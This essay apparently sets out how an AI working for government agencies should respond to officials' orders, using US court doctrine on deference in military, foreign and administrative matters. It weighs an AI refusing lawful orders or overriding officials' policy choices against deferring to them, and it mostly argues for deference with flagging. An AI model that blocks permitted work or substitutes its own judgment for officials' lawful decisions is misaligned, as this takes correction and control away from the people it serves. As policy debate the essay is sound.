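The reply's point about discipline applies only weakly to AI. Crawford defended uniforms partly because they build unity and morale, and software has no morale to protect. Commanders still need to know in advance what a system will refuse, especially since identical copies would all refuse together. Civilian control is the stronger reason for obedience, but Congress shares that control, so civilian control cannot justify an order to ignore a clear statute.

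Neither reason justifies keeping quiet. Effron defended obedience partly because soldiers could take their objections to inspectors and Congress. An AI that is 30 per cent sure an order is illegal should also say so, as long as it doesn't raise so many doubts that officers stop reading them.

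## Deference in foreign affairs and military matters

Judges decide many disputes about diplomacy and war. The Supreme Court more often defers to the President on some point in these disputes than dismisses them, although lower courts dismiss more of them. A court that defers, unlike one that dismisses the case, rules on the official's act, but it takes part of the official's account on trust. If an AI can see that this part is false, the ruling is little evidence of whether the act was legal.

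How much judges defer to the executive varies a great deal. They refuse to hear claims that a missile strike was a mistake. But in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court decided for itself whether a statute let the President impose tariffs.

| Degree of review | What the reviewer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Dismisses the claim without ruling on the act | El-Shifa (2010), a missile strike |
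| Procedure only | Checks the required steps, not the judgment itself | Egan (1988), a security clearance |
| Rational basis | Upholds the act if a legitimate reason could plausibly explain it | Trump v. Hawaii (2018), a ban on entry |
| Honest judgment | Asks whether the evidence could support the President's finding | The first appeal ruling on troops in Los Angeles (June 2025) |
| Independent | Decides the question without deferring | Learning Resources (2026), tariffs |

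A judge can use several of these in one case, for example by accepting the President's facts and then interpreting the statute independently.

### What Congress has authorised

Government lawyers who want deference often cite United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp. (1936). Congress had authorised President Franklin Roosevelt to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. Prosecutors charged Curtiss-Wright with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia, and the company argued that Congress had given away too much of its power. The Court disagreed, and Justice George Sutherland added that the President is the "sole organ" of the nation in international relations. The phrase comes from an 1800 speech in which John Marshall, then a congressman, defended President John Adams for handing over a fugitive under a treaty. Roosevelt and Adams both had legal authority for what they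 did, so neither episode shows that a President may ignore a statute.

Justice Robert Jackson gave a better guide in the Steel Seizure case, Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). He judged a President's power by what Congress had done. That power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, as it authorised Roosevelt's embargo, and uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. In Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), no statute specifically let the President suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. The Court upheld the suspension largely because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. The President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, because he must then show that the Constitution gives him a power Congress cannot limit.

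Presidents rarely succeed in showing that they may disregard an Act of Congress, but one did in Zivotofsky v. Kerry (2015), the second Supreme Court decision in the Jerusalem passport dispute. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that the President alone decides which foreign governments and territorial claims the United States recognises, and that Congress could not make him contradict his own position in a passport. Kennedy declined to rely on Curtiss-Wright to give the President exclusive control of diplomacy. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, noting that the Court had never before accepted a President's direct defiance of an Act of Congress in foreign affairs.

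That decision counts against having an AI refuse every order that plainly breaks a statute. The passport law used the word "shall", just like the benefit statute in order (b). A State Department AI that refused to leave "Israel" out of a passport would have read the statute correctly but been wrong about the law, because the Court held the statute unconstitutional thirteen years after Congress passed it. When an official says that a statute is unconstitutional, the AI therefore has to ask whether the Constitution gives the power to the President alone. The President alone can recognise foreign states, but Congress has the power over spending on benefits. If the answer is disputed, the AI should flag the order and not refuse it.

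### Security clearances and the entry ban

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a naval base that serviced Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance because of his criminal record and drinking problems, then dismissed him because the job required one. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing his appeal could check whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but could not decide whether Egan was a risk. The justices reasoned that assessing that risk meant making a prediction about his future conduct, and that outsiders without the relevant expertise could not sensibly review such a prediction.

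*Egan* describes courts as reluctant to interfere in military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Lawyers who cite the opinion for broad presidential discretion can easily overlook that qualification and how small the original dispute was. Justice Brett Kavanaugh cited it in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) to support the President's "great discretion" to decide when he needs the National Guard.

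Trump v. Hawaii (2018) concerned a proclamation that restricted entry from eight countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. The statute allows the President to bar foreigners whose entry he "finds" would harm the national interest. Roberts, writing for five justices, read this wording as leaving almost every choice to the President. The challengers also alleged religious discrimination and pointed to Trump's campaign call for a ban on Muslims. The majority considered his statements but asked only whether the policy could reasonably rest on a security reason unconnected to religious hostility, and concluded that it could.

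Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that hostility to Muslims was the better explanation. She compared the decision to Korematsu v. United States (1944), in which the Court accepted the army's claim that Japanese Americans on the West Coast were a danger. Roberts rejected the comparison but repudiated Korematsu. In 2011 the Justice Department acknowledged that its lawyers had not told the Korematsu Court about an intelligence report that undermined the army's case, so the justices had deferred to the army without knowing that the government's own experts disputed its claim.

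### A drone strike in Yemen

An American drone killed Salem bin Ali Jaber in the Yemeni village of Khashamir in August 2012, according to his family's complaint. He was an imam who had just preached against al-Qaeda's attacks on civilians. The drone's four missiles also killed a local policeman and three visitors, who seem to have been the targets. The family argued that Yemeni forces could have stopped the visitors at checkpoints earlier in the day, and that an allied base was about three kilometres away. They asked a court to declare that the strike violated international law and two American statutes.

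The D.C. Circuit's *Ahmed Salem bin Ali Jaber v. United States of America* (2017) dismissed the Jaber family's suit over a military strike as a political question. It followed *El-Shifa*, where the same court had dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese factory that American missiles destroyed in 1998. The owners said the plant made medicine, not chemical weapons. Under *El-Shifa*, judges may decide whether the government had legal authority to act but not whether military action was wise, and a plaintiff cannot avoid this limit by citing a statute. The Jaber family cited statutes, but ruling for them would have required the judges to decide whether an urgent military purpose justified the strike.

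The same distinction can apply within a single statute. The D.C. Circuit recalled an earlier case about the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, in which judges could check whether a group was foreign and had engaged in terrorist activity, but not whether that activity threatened American security.

An AI that helps plan strikes cannot adopt this division unchanged. The family also alleged that the danger to nearby civilians was excessive compared with the military objective, and the court treated this as a question about the wisdom of the strike. But the law of war forbids attacks that can be expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and it binds the commander even if no judge will review the decision. The commander still decides how much the target matters, but the AI should estimate the harm and tell the commander when it looks excessive.

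The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had drawn the line differently in Al-Shimari v. CACI (2016), which concerned alleged torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. It held that judges can hear claims about contractors' acts that were unlawful when committed, even if the military controlled those acts. The D.C. Circuit objected that a court would then have to decide the merits before it knew whether it had the power to hear the case. This is a fair objection to a rule for courts, but an AI does not have to establish jurisdiction, so it can begin by asking whether the act is unlawful.

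### Troops in American cities

The most direct recent test of deference concerned the National Guard, which state governors normally command. Federal law lets the President take control of Guard units if there is a rebellion or a danger of one, or if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, Trump called up 4,000 members of the California Guard. Governor Gavin Newsom sued, and a trial judge ruled for the state.

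The government relied on Martin v. Mott (1827). Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, had refused to report for duty during the War of 1812 and later argued that the legal conditions for calling out the militia had not existed. The Supreme Court held that the authority to decide whether they existed belonged "exclusively to the President" and that his decision was conclusive. Justice Joseph Story worried that armies could not function if every soldier judged for himself whether an emergency had arisen. His reasoning applies better to an AI that receives an order than to a court hearing a governor's lawsuit, because the AI, like Mott, is deciding whether to obey.

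A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit put the trial judge's ruling on hold. It rejected the claim that no court could review the President's decision, but concluded that Martin still required deference to his factual assertions, according to Reason (2025). Right Now Oregon's *Court backs federalization of Oregon Guard rejecting state challenge* (2025) quotes the resulting test from a later ruling on troops in Portland: the President's finding had to reflect "a colorable assessment of the facts and law within a range of honest judgment". Judge Marsha Berzon objected in the Ninth Circuit's *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) that this approach deferred too much and misread the statute.

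The Portland ruling shows how deference can go wrong. The panel relied partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false (Los Angeles Times, *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard*, 2026). The dissenting judge had warned of a deployment "under false pretenses" (OPB, *Federal appeals court will rehear case over National Guard deployment to Portland*, 2025). Eight days after the ruling, the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case.

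In December 2025 the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Illinois on different grounds. By 6 votes to 3 it refused to let Trump deploy the Guard in Illinois while the case continued. The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the military, not civilian agents. Another statute generally bars the military from enforcing the law, so the President probably has to identify a separate legal power to use soldiers for law enforcement before he can claim that they are unable to do it. The government had not identified one. The majority expressly left open whether courts may review a President's findings.

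Justice Samuel Alito dissented, complaining that Illinois had abandoned this reading of the statute before the Court raised it. He also thought the violence against federal officers, more than 30 of whom had been injured by early October, easily justified the President's decision. The ruling is provisional, since the majority described only what the law "likely" requires.

On 23 October 2026 the panel that had first let the Los Angeles deployment continue ruled against it by 2 votes to 1. RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) reports that the majority accepted there had been violence but found no organised uprising. Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* adds that the claim of a rebellion fell outside the "range of honest judgment", which shows that the deferential test has limits. Judge Mark Bennett dissented because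 he thought the panel should have let the government drop its appeal, as it had asked to do. As Just Security noted after the Illinois ruling, a President could still invoke the Insurrection Act or claim an inherent power to send regular troops, though the Court's reasoning makes both harder.

### Deportations and tariffs

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the President detain and remove citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". In March 2025 Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States, and the government used the Act to deport alleged members. The Supreme Court ruled in April that detainees must receive notice and can challenge their removal, but only in the district where the government holds them. The justices split 5–4 on where such cases belong, but Kavanaugh stressed that all nine agreed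 "judicial review is available", as MS NOW's *Supreme Court splits 5-4 to grant Trump emergency relief* reports.

A majority of a Fifth Circuit panel then accepted the government's own facts and still found no war, invasion or predatory incursion (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025, *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals*). Judge Andrew Oldham argued in dissent that second-guessing the President on such a matter was "contrary to more than 200 years of precedent" (Associated Press' *Appeals court rules Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act*). The full court set the panel's ruling aside to rehear the case, but in August 2026 it dismissed the case as moot because the government had deported the three plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law. It did not decide whether a gang can "invade" the country. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the plaintiffs,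 maintains that the Supreme Court's order against removals without proper notice remains in force, according to La Opinión's *Corte frena desafío a la ley que Trump invocó para deportar inmigrantes* (2026).

The Supreme Court did settle the tariff case. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" imports after he declares an emergency over a foreign threat. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs that at one point reached 145 per cent on most Chinese goods. The government argued that no court could review the declarations. In February 2026 the Court held, 6–3, that the Act does not authorise any tariffs, so Roberts did not need to decide whether the emergencies were real. He noted that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that the government could not name another statute in which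 a power to "regulate" included a power to tax.

The justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words before they read a statute as granting an extraordinary power. Roberts also relied on that doctrine and refused to make an exception for foreign affairs, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case. Kavanaugh, in dissent, argued that Congress often wants the President to have flexibility abroad and that courts should not demand unusually clear words in foreign affairs statutes.

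### Facts, predictions and the meaning of a statute

A President who sends troops or deports gang members usually makes three kinds of claims. He asserts facts, such as that rioters injured federal officers. He predicts danger, for example that the officers will not cope without soldiers. He also interprets a statute, for example by treating a gang's crimes as an "invasion".

The courts deferred very little on the meaning of statutes in these cases. An AI should not accept an interpretation merely because a senior official states it, especially after a court has rejected it. Suppose an officer asks a Pentagon AI to draft a new order calling up a state's National Guard on the ground that federal agents cannot enforce immigration law there. The AI should explain how the Supreme Court read "regular forces" and ask what authority the military has to enforce the law in that state. The Court's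 reading was provisional, so if government lawyers offer a serious new argument, the AI should flag the order. If a court has forbidden that deployment, the AI should refuse to help carry it out.

On predictions, however, Egan is persuasive even for a well-informed AI, because somebody has to decide how much risk the country should accept, and voters can hold the President responsible for the decision. The AI can give its own forecast and then work from the official's. It should still check that the right person has made the required judgment. Kavanaugh would have decided the Illinois case on that basis, because Trump did not appear to have found that the *military* was unable to enforce the law.

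An AI may also have produced the prediction. If an official signs a model's threat assessment without reading it, a judge who defers to the official is really deferring to the model. The agency's records should show who adopted the assessment and what that person saw.

How far an AI should accept an official's facts depends on which records it can see. If it has only a summary, it should usually assume that the facts are true and ask whether they meet the legal test, as the Fifth Circuit panel did, and record that it relied on the summary. If it also has the underlying intelligence, it should check the summary against it. Courts presume that officials reached their findings properly, and that presumption makes sense only if someone inside the government has checked. An AI with access to the right records might have caught the false Portland data before the lawyers used it in court.

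An official's statement can, however, conflict with other documents without being a lie. The trial judge in the Illinois case distrusted two officials' sworn statements partly because they omitted that grand juries had declined to indict three of the people arrested. Alito pointed out that the judge had not established whether the officials knew this at the time. An AI that compares documents could easily make the same mistake, or could miss a report on a network it can't access. It should take the discrepancy to the officer and the agency's lawyers and let them explain it. Refusing makes sense only if the true facts plainly remove the legal basis for the order and nobody will correct the record.

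Order (c), to plan strikes in an unauthorised war, also separates into these parts. Predicting whether strikes on Iran would make Americans safer is the President's job. Whether Iran was preparing an attack is partly a question of fact, which the AI may be able to check. The President's need for speed or secrecy does not change what "hostilities" means in the War Powers Resolution.

### Why defer at all

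Those who favour deference say that judges see little secret intelligence, work slowly, know less than the military and cannot be removed by voters. To illustrate the need for speed, Kavanaugh imagined a mob threatening to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia when the local police are outnumbered and regular troops cannot arrive in time. He read the Illinois decision as barring the President from calling up the Guard under the statute at issue even then. Alito added that only the President and his subordinates can weigh a deployment at home against the country's other military needs.

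An AI on a classified network may have both information and speed, but the arguments for deference based on accountability and the harm delay can cause still apply to it. They are good reasons for it to accept an official's prediction and raise any doubts quickly, but they do not give the official a power that Congress withheld.

Judges also decide such cases without taking over foreign policy. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Boumediene v. Bush (2008), about prisoners held at Guantanamo Bay. The Supreme Court accepted the government's position that Cuba was legally sovereign there. It then considered how much control the United States had in practice, and ruled that the prisoners could challenge their detention. In the tariff case, Roberts claimed "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs" (The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs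 Core to Trump Economic Agenda*), but he didn't need any to interpret the statute.

A President who can avoid review by labeling an act "foreign affairs" can escape almost any statute. At the Fifth Circuit's hearing in January 2026, Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod asked whether a President could have used the Alien Enemies Act against the Beatles as a "British invasion". The government's lawyer said yes and added that only Congress could stop the President, according to The Independent's *Would President Donald Trump deport The Beatles?* (2026). Reason columnist Jacob Sullum sees a pattern, since the administration has made similar arguments about tariffs, troops and the White House ballroom.

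Congressional oversight is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the Jaber opinion, also wrote a separate opinion criticising the law she had applied. She thought El-Shifa made sense for a rare strike, but not for a procedure that the government repeats hundreds or thousands of times, and she called congressional oversight "a joke". Her concern applies even more strongly to government AI, which could repeat a doubtful decision far more often than any drone crew.

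Officials can also cite national security in matters that are not military. Suppose the official in order (b) stops the benefit payments "for reasons of national security". The AI should ask which provision makes security a ground for withholding them. If the statute contains a security waiver, the official can decide whether the danger justifies using it, and the AI should accept that judgment. If the statute has no such waiver, the department still has to pay.

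## Separating legal questions from policy choices

Orders (a) and (b) concern ordinary domestic government, where judges have more practice separating law from policy than they have in war or diplomacy. The Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide "all relevant questions of law" themselves but to overturn an agency's policy only if it is arbitrary or capricious. An AI could adopt this division more easily than the political question doctrine, because it separates the legal and policy questions within a single decision instead of keeping the whole dispute out of court.

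### Who decides what a statute means

In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service adopted a rule that could make owners of herring boats pay for the observers who collect data on board. The Service estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, enough to cut an owner's annual returns by as much as a fifth. The statute allows the Service to require observers and makes owners pay for them in certain other fisheries, but it does not mention payment by owners of herring boats.

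Two appeals courts upheld the rule under *Chevron* (1984), which told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that every statute has a "single, best meaning" and that judges must find it for themselves. They may still learn from an agency's reading, particularly if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it, but they need not accept it. Roberts also rejected the government's argument that settling an ambiguity amounts to policymaking.

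Agencies still kept a good deal of power. Congress can give an agency discretion by statute, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then decides how far that discretion extends and leaves the choices within it to the agency.

Loper Bright gives the power of independent interpretation to courts, so it does not entitle an AI to block a rule whenever it prefers another reading of the statute. An AI working for the Service in 2020 might well have concluded that herring boats could not be charged. One appeals judge agreed, but most of the judges who heard the two cases in the lower courts did not. The AI should have reported its reading and continued drafting. Since 2024 there has been more reason to report such a disagreement, because courts no longer defer to an official's reading on the ground that the statute is ambiguous.

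### The choices that remain

An agency that stays within its statute must still give reasons for its decisions. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), which concerned a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. When the Department of Transportation issued the rule in 1977, it expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 per cent of new cars. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, and owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The department concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives, and it dropped the whole requirement.

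All nine justices found a gap in that reasoning because the department had not explained why, if detachable belts were the problem, it didn't require airbags. Under State Farm, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts support its choice. Its decision normally fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. But judges may not substitute their own policy for the agency's. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) argues that the Court should not weaken agencies' duty to justify their decisions.

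The justices split 5–4 on whether the department had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts. Justice Rehnquist, who thought it had, observed that a President from another party had taken office, and called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reappraising a programme's costs and benefits. He added in a footnote that a new administration may not refuse to enforce laws it dislikes. The proposed line for AI is very close to his position, since it lets elections change policy but not the statute.

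In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same division to individual words. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin after writing more than 3,600 pages on the railway's environmental effects. An appeals court wanted more analysis of the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed. The statute requires a "detailed" report, and he accepted that judges decide what "detailed" means. But he wrote that the agency decides which details a particular report needs, because that is mostly a question of fact. He added that judges should be even more reluctant to overrule an agency on whether an effect is "significant" or an alternative "feasible".

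Bolinder (2026) insists that courts must first establish whether the agency had legal authority and only then examine its reasons, because a good explanation cannot give the agency a power that Congress withheld. An AI should work in the same order. Otherwise, a persuasive memo about a plan's benefits may distract it from the fact that no statute permits the plan.

### Decisions not to enforce

Agencies have the most freedom when they decide not to act against a violation. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop those states from using drugs for lethal injection that it had not approved for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a refusal. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Court, cited agencies' limited resources and added that an agency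 that does nothing usually coerces nobody, and that prosecutors have long had a similar choice. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* connects this tradition to the political question doctrine and to newer practices, such as agreements to drop a prosecution if the defendant accepts certain conditions.

The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* explains that Congress can remove the presumption by giving the agency guidelines to follow. One labour statute provided that the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue if he found probable cause to believe that a union election had broken the law, and the Court had allowed review of his refusal to sue. But "shall" does not always have this effect. The drug statute in Heckler provided that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, and the Court refused to read it as a command to prosecute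 every violator. An AI that treated every "shall" in a statute as a duty would get the drug case wrong.

The Court also left open what judges should do if an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its statutory responsibilities. Justice Thurgood Marshall thought the presumption against reviewing refusals to enforce conflicted with the rule of law, and he would have reviewed them, though with deference. An AI that handles an agency's complaints may notice abandonment before anyone else does, because it can see whether the agency ever acts on low-priority complaints. No statute sets how many complaints an agency can ignore before it has abdicated its responsibilities, so the AI should flag the pattern and keep to the official's priorities in the meantime.

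### The two benefit orders

Order (a), the cut to the lowest level the statute allows, passes the test of authority once the AI confirms the minimum. The secretary must still give reasons. If the department's own forecast shows serious hardship, the draft should mention it and give the secretary's answer, which may simply be that the saving matters more to this administration. Following State Farm helps the secretary make a cut that survives in court. The decision gives the AI no ground for refusing a cut because it finds the reasons weak, since judges will examine those reasons later and can send the rule back. If the secretary tells the AI to write that no forecast exists, the AI should refuse to include that false statement.

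Heckler doesn't cover order (b), the instruction to stop payments, even if an official defends it as a decision about enforcement priorities. Heckler concerns an agency that declines to pursue someone who may have broken the law, whereas the families in order (b) have broken no law and the statute directs the department to pay them. Rehnquist's point about coercion doesn't apply either, because stopping the payments takes away something the law gives the families. Unless another provision allows an exception, the order fits the description in Rehnquist's footnote. If the official had instead told the AI to stop looking for small overpayments, the order would probably fall under Heckler, and the AI should follow it.

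### Why policy belongs to elected officials

Two honest officials could accept the same forecast for order (a) and still disagree about the cut. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls attributed such disagreements to what he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence on hard questions is complex, people weigh the same considerations differently, and their judgments depend partly on their life experience. A better forecast may narrow the disagreement, but it will not end it, even if neither official is stupid or selfish.

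Rawls used the idea mainly to explain lasting disagreement about religion and the good life, and he still wanted constitutional protection for basic liberties. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, applies it to justice and rights as well and asks who should have the last word. His argument runs as follows:

1. The society has democratic institutions in reasonably good working order, including a legislature elected by all adults.
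2. It has courts in similarly good order, whose judges do not represent voters.
3. Most citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
4. They nevertheless disagree, in good faith, about what those rights require.
5. They need a common rule despite the disagreement, so they need a procedure for choosing one.
6. Reasons concerning outcomes do not clearly favour courts. By the time a case reaches the highest courts, almost nothing is left of the real people it began with, and judges spend much of their effort on precedents and the wording of old texts.
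7. Reasons concerning process favour the legislature, because citizens have equal votes in choosing representatives, who then vote as equals.
8. Courts should therefore not overrule the legislature about rights.

The argument depends mostly on the seventh premise. A citizen who loses a vote can be told that her opinion counted as much as anyone else's, but this is not true if five judges outvote four to decide the issue. It is even less true if an AI refuses to carry out a lawful benefit cut, because the people who trained it would then have more influence over the benefit than millions of voters.

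Waldron argues against courts striking down statutes, and he expressly leaves aside judicial review of executive officials. His reasoning supports deferring to the secretary in order (a) only because Congress voted to let the secretary choose. In order (b), it supports upholding the statute over the official's decision.

Critics of Waldron concentrate on the sixth premise. *In Defense of Judicial Review* replies that anyone committed to rights must also show that courts lose more in democratic legitimacy than they gain in better results. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, suggests that failing to protect a right is often worse than protecting it too much, so a second institution with a veto may be worth having even if judges are no wiser than legislators. Someone could defend an AI's veto the same way if its forecasts were good enough. The argument fails for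 order (a), though, because people dispute what counts as a better result. Fallon's reasoning also requires a right that officials might violate, and the families have no legal right to more than the minimum.

The first premise can fail too. *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review* (Hutchinson, 2008) quotes Waldron's conclusion as one about "reasonably democratic societies". Tennessee before Baker v. Carr may not have qualified, because its legislators kept power by refusing to redraw the district map. That does not mean an AI should decide for itself whether a legislature is democratic enough to obey. Almost every faction thinks the system is rigged when it loses, and a model could pick up that belief from its training text. Broken elections weaken an official's claim to obedience, but the AI has not been elected either. In the most alarming cases, it would not need a theory of democracy.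 An order to cancel a congressional election, for example, conflicts with the statute that sets the date.

### Words that contain a value judgment

Reasonable people also disagree about law, as 5–4 decisions show. But in a legal dispute, somebody with authority has already made a choice, and the parties disagree about what it was. This distinction works well when Congress has written "30 days" and much less well when it has written "reasonable", "necessary" or "emergency". Justice Kagan, dissenting in Loper Bright, gave the example of a statute on flights over the Grand Canyon that called for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet". Applying it requires deciding how quiet the park should be, over how much of its area and for how many hours a day, and she doubted that judges would find the answer in the text.

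The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly applies to an ordinary car. It is unclear whether the rule applies to a bicycle or a motorized toy car, because the people who wrote it did not consider every object someone might bring into the park. In Hart's view, existing law does not settle such a case, so a judge has to choose, guided by the rule's purpose, and in doing so makes a little new law.

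On Hart's account, an AI confined to legality could refuse when an act is clearly illegal, but should not refuse when it is uncertain how a rule applies. Refusing in an uncertain case would itself be making law, which nobody has authorised the AI to do. The AI could instead tell the official that the law is unsettled and describe the available choices.

Ronald Dworkin, who later held Hart's chair at Oxford, denied that law runs out in this way. His favourite example was Riggs v. Palmer (1889), in which a young man poisoned his grandfather and claimed his inheritance under the will. New York's statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the property because no one should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that this principle was already part of the law and bound the judges, so they were not free to choose. He thought that even a hard case nearly always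 has a right answer, which is the one that fits past legal decisions and shows them in their best moral light. To explain the method, he imagined Hercules, a judge of superhuman patience and learning.

Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, has to decide which interpretation is morally best. Even a language model that had read every reported case would have to make moral judgments if it followed his method when the law was unclear, so limiting it to questions of legality would not keep it away from values. Dworkin also conceded that nobody can prove a right answer to everyone's satisfaction, and two models from different companies could each apply his method carefully and disagree. Having the right answer also does not give anyone the authority to impose it.

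Roberts's phrase "single, best meaning" sounds like Dworkin, whereas Chevron was closer to Hart because it treated ambiguity as a gap for the agency to fill. An agency can write instructions for an AI without settling this debate, since on either view the AI should refuse only when the illegality is clear. In unclear cases, the AI should give the reading it thinks best and the strongest alternative. Readers who agree with Hart can treat these as options, and those who agree with Dworkin can look for the better one.

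To work out who should apply a vague legal term, an AI has to look at who the law addresses and what power it gives them, as well as at how vague the term is. When Congress tells an agency to set a "reasonable" fee, it probably wants the agency to choose the amount. But judges, not the police, decide which searches are "unreasonable" under the Fourth Amendment. "Invasion" in the Alien Enemies Act is also vague, but the Fifth Circuit panel interpreted it without deferring to the President.

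### A water emergency

A hypothetical statute allows a department's secretary to declare a water emergency for up to 60 days. A reservoir must first have fallen below 30 per cent of its capacity, and the shortage must "seriously threaten public health". The secretary may then take measures "reasonably necessary" to protect the supply. During a drought, the secretary tells the department's AI to draft a declaration and an order cutting off all the farms that use the reservoir.

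The reservoir holds 145 million cubic metres. That is 29 per cent of the 500 million it was designed to hold, but 31.5 per cent of the 460 million it can hold now that silt has built up. Whether the secretary has any emergency power depends on what "capacity" means, which is a legal question even though it looks like an engineering one. If the department has published figures based on the design capacity for decades, that is good evidence for the secretary's reading, though a court would not have to accept it. The AI should tell the department's lawyers that the declaration depends on this point, and continue drafting, since people may need the water. If the reservoir held 170 million cubic metres, it would be at least 34 per cent full by either measure, and the AI should refuse to write that the condition is met and ask whether another statute would help.

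The threat to health is partly a question of fact. The towns' intake pipe stops working when storage falls to 55 million cubic metres, which leaves 90 million to use. Farms take 1 million a day and towns take half a million, so the usable water will last 60 days. Suppose the AI estimates a one-in-five chance that no rain will fall by then. It can check the gauges and defend its estimate, but neither will establish whether a one-in-five chance of dry taps is "serious". Congress left that to the secretary, and the AI should accept the secretary's judgment even if it would have called the risk tolerable. If the chance were one in a million, "serious" could not plausibly describe it, and the secretary's finding would be close to a pretence.

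The remaining question is what is "reasonably necessary". Cutting off the farms would make the water last 180 days. Halving their supply would make it last 90 days, save many of the crops and, on the AI's estimate, reduce the chance of dry taps to one in fifty. The AI should present this alternative to the secretary, because ignoring an obvious one is risky under State Farm. If the secretary still prefers the complete cut, perhaps because a city without water would be a catastrophe, the AI should draft that order. An order lasting 90 days would raise a legal problem, because the statute allows only 60.

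Real emergency statutes often set fewer conditions that an AI can check. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the President declare a national emergency but doesn't define one. An AI asked to draft such a declaration can confirm that it names the statutes whose powers the President intends to use, as the Act requires, and that those powers cover the planned measures, but it has no legal standard for deciding whether the situation is bad enough to count as an emergency.

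### Lawful choices made for unlawful reasons

Suppose the secretary cuts off only ten of the reservoir's forty irrigation districts, and all ten voted against the governing party. The statute permits selective cuts, but the order is unlawful if the secretary chose those districts to punish their voters. Congress did not intend the secretary to consider punishment, and punishing voters for how they voted would also violate the Constitution. Lawyers call the official explanation in such a case a pretext.

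The Supreme Court found a pretext in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after he took office and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court held that he could lawfully have added the question but that his explanation appeared to be contrived, and it sent the matter back to him. Chief Justice Roberts also accepted that officials may have unstated reasons, including political ones. So if an AI finds that a secretary hopes to please voters with order (a), that does not make the secretary's stated reason a pretext.

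Patterns can also be evidence, as in Yick Wo v. Hopkins (1886), where San Francisco had refused permits to some 200 Chinese laundry owners while granting them to nearly all the other applicants. An AI could find such patterns quickly. If twenty of the forty districts had voted against the party, the chance that ten districts picked at random would all come from those twenty would be about 1 in 4,600. But nobody picks irrigation districts at random, and the opposition districts may grow the crops that need the most water. A better test is to check the secretary's own explanation. If the secretary claims to have cut off the ten largest users, and seven of the ten largest are government strongholds that still have water, the explanation is false, whatever the true motive was.

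Even a false explanation does not prove an unlawful motive, since the secretary may have worked from an old list. The AI should ask about the discrepancy and take it to the inspector general if the answer makes no sense. It should refuse when the instruction itself includes the unlawful reason, such as "cut off the districts that voted against us". A message linking a payment to the decision would be equally clear evidence of bribery. Justice Brennan noted in Heckler that courts might review even a refusal to enforce if the agency had made it in return for a bribe.

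Courts do not normally question officials about their private motives without strong signs of bad faith. An AI with access to a department's email could investigate everyone's motives constantly, and it would find something embarrassing about most decisions. It should act on what it encounters during its task and leave searches of officials' mail to authorized investigators.

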